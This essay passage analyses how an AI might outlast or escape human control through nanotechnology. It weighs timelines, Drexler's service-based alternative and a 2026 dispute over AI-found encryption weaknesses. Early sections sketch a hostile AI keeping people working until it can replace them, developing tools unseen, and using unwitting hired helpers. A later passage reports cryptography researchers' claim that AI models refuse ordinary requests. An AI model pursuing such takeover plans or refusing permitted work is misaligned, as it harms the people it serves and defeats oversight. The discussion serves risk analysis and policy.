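An AI without nanotechnology would need people for longer. Its chips would wear out, and people run the mines, power stations and factories needed to replace them. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in less than seven years. An AI that planned to outlive humanity would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until it had a substitute for them.

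Ordinary robots could replace human workers, so an AI might stop depending on people long before nanotechnology arrived. That dependence also protects people only if they notice the danger and can refuse to cooperate. An AI that controlled a government or a large company might have plenty of willing workers.

An attack without warning would also be less likely. Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed specialists for its 2015 review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. They thought that a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government ran a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They had human researchers in mind, and an AI could do the design work unseen. But it would still have to obtain instruments and unusual molecules and test one generation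 of tools after another, which would be hard to hide for years.

However, somebody would have to be watching, and the review found only a few small organisations devoted to the subject. One of them, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which later published Freitas and Merkle's roadmap, had an income of $2,194 in 2013.

The review focused mainly on what people would do with the technology. Factories that could make more factories would let a country, or even a small group, produce new weapons cheaply and in large numbers. Two countries might race to develop the technology first, or one might attack the other to keep it from succeeding. Drexler and others told the reviewers that these dangers were more pressing than grey goo, which someone would have to design deliberately. These dangers don't require a hostile AI and would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owners asked.

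### Which technology should come first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should want superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help them survive nanotechnology, for example by designing defences. Nanotechnology would not help them much with superintelligence, and could increase the danger by providing far more powerful computers before anyone knew how to control the AI running on them.

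Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if people face it without a superintelligence's help, and superintelligence itself has a 20 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent, because a superintelligence that doesn't cause a catastrophe would prevent one from nanotechnology.

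Bostrom recognised that a later superintelligence would give people more time to learn how to control it. In this example, if the extra time reduced the risk from superintelligence to 11 per cent, the two orders would be about equally dangerous. Which order is safer therefore depends on how well people would use the extra time.

AI has advanced so much faster than mechanosynthesis since 2014 that Bostrom's preferred order, superintelligence before nanotechnology, now looks likely, though nobody arranged it. How long the gap between them would be is less certain. If it were a few weeks, people would have no chance to prepare for nanotechnology separately, and the outcome would depend on whether the AI was safe. If it were decades, they would have time to prepare, but a friendly superintelligence would also take longer to build any defences that needed nanotechnology.

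### Many services instead of one agent

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly imagine a superintelligence as a single agent with goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) describes a different possibility, which he calls comprehensive AI services. AI research and development consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks. As developers automate more of these tasks, AI improves faster, but the improvements go into a shared stock of methods and tools, so no single system has to seek more intelligence for itself. The result is an ever wider range of services, including the service of creating new ones.

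Drexler's main example is translation. A system could know more history and chemistry than any person and still only translate text. He accepts that many services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but he expects their tasks, time and resources to be limited. For important decisions, he expects AI to offer several plans and people to choose among them, because leaders would not want to give up their power to a system that guessed what they wanted.

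Nanotechnology developed this way might still take only a few years. One service could propose molecular tools, another could check for errors, and a third could run the microscopes, with people approving each stage. An AI would be much less likely to develop the technology in secret. Drexler worries more about the people in charge, and about whether their organisations' aims are good for everyone else.

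After the talk, someone asked whether one system that was good at everything would outcompete a collection of specialised ones. Drexler answered that training a single system to be competent at everything was not a coherent idea, since organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis are separate tasks. This part of the proposal has held up poorly, since by 2026 the same general-purpose model could design proteins and control a simulated robot. His expectation that AI would work on limited tasks has held up better, as OpenAI's research agents mostly do jobs that people give them. But a developer can join many limited tasks into a long project, and at some point the combined system behaves much like the single agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

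### Too many decisions at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about how many decisions would arrive together. They imagine the past century happening ten times faster. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice.

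If technology advanced by a century in a decade, governments might have to answer all of these questions within a few years:

- Who may build new weapons, such as drone swarms or those that nanotechnology makes possible?
- How can a country stop the people who control its best AI from seizing power?
- How can people avoid making one set of values permanent by accident?
- Do any AI systems deserve rights?
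- Who owns the resources of space?
- How will people know what is true when AI can produce endless persuasive arguments?

Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test. If they took as long to agree on a nanotechnology treaty while technology advanced ten times faster than normal, 230 years' worth of progress at the normal rate would happen before they signed it.

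MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a superintelligence to help solve these problems, but some of the problems will arrive before it does, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, rivals are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead. A superintelligence's advice also would not remove delays written into law. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its main meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

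This argument depends on the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, but not on nanotechnology, because any mix of important inventions would cause the same crowding.

### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

Cryptography has already provided a small example of AI discoveries coming faster than institutions can adapt. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers). In the notice, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency revealed that AI companies had found problems with some of the encryption now in use. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later; better encryption cannot protect those copies.

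Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were moving their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The discoveries had taken months, but the move would take even these two companies until the following year, although they knew what the weaknesses were.

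The government reportedly wanted to slow the research as well. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with officials since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings.

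On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause, as DiMolfetta notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). Several news organisations reported that it had, so it probably did, though the exact terms of the request are unclear.

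The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser also argues that people come to trust encryption because it has survived attacks. The article supports careful disclosure, including coordination with security agencies, but treats this as separate from slowing discovery. It discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

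The second argument is stronger. A pause might delay adversaries a little, especially if they would otherwise steal the results, but it would also leave defenders less sure of the replacement. Many post-quantum systems rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and on 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of them. Without such research, defenders would not know that the attack exists or that, according to Goldwasser, it would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use today.

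On 8 December Anthropic also banned customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) fears that such rules will cripple academic research, and reports that AI models have begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary requests. Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions with its Opus model, but cryptographers are such a small share of users that this could still include most of their work.

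Nanotechnology would give defenders an advantage they lacked in this case. Anyone with a copy of an attack on encryption and enough computers can use it, but someone who stole the design of a molecular factory would still have to build the factory. However, officials learned about the encryption weaknesses only because the companies chose to tell them. Officials could not count on a hostile AI, or a company that wanted the weapon for itself, to do the same.

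### What to prepare

Each view of the timeline leads to different advice.

| Expected time | Main recommendation | Value of waiting for warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | An international halt to work on superintelligence | None, since the first sign could be the attack |
| A few years | Institutions, agreements and AI tools that are ready before progress speeds up | Limited, since a warning might come only months ahead |
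| Decades | Stronger defences, and institutions that can adapt as evidence comes in | High, since policy could follow the evidence |

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the halt. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keep advanced AI available to many parties, and make its developers accountable. They also propose building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making, removing rules that prevent officials from using AI, and starting to write laws for digital minds and space. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means reducing the harm that any misuse or accident can do, and they oppose policies that would concentrate AI in a few hands.

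Some of this advice conflicts. Wide access to advanced AI would be reckless if the first superintelligence could destroy the world in weeks. But if AI will change the world slowly, a halt would be a serious mistake, because it would delay new medicines and much else for little gain in safety. No compromise removes this disagreement, so people will have to act on their best guess about how fast the change will come.

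Other measures make sense whichever view is right, such as replacing vulnerable encryption and making the next replacement easier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that an organisation's readiness should be judged by how easily it can switch encryption methods, since any particular method may fail. These steps would not stop a superintelligence, but they would help against people who used weaker AI.

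Developers should also have to test models for dangerous abilities before release and report serious discoveries to a government body that can act on them. Something like this already exists informally. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A published procedure would be harder to abuse and would not depend on companies volunteering what they find. If AI progress turned out to be slow, the downside would be some unnecessary testing.

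Governments can also prepare to make decisions faster. They could decide in advance who may approve an emergency vaccine or shut down a data centre, and shorten notice periods that exist only by custom. This would matter most if they had to make many decisions within a few years, but it would be useful in any pandemic or war.

Finally, someone should track progress towards nanotechnology itself. Laboratories that make custom proteins or DNA could check who is ordering them and why, which would at least make it harder for an AI to work through an unsuspecting hired helper. A few specialists could follow the field's published results and its purchases of unusual equipment. GiveWell listed such monitoring among the things a donor could fund, along with policy research and meetings to settle what is feasible. It was much less sure about funding the technology directly. The physicist Richard Jones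 estimated that $150 million over ten years would greatly enlarge the field, but GiveWell's reviewers could not tell whether faster progress would do more good than harm.
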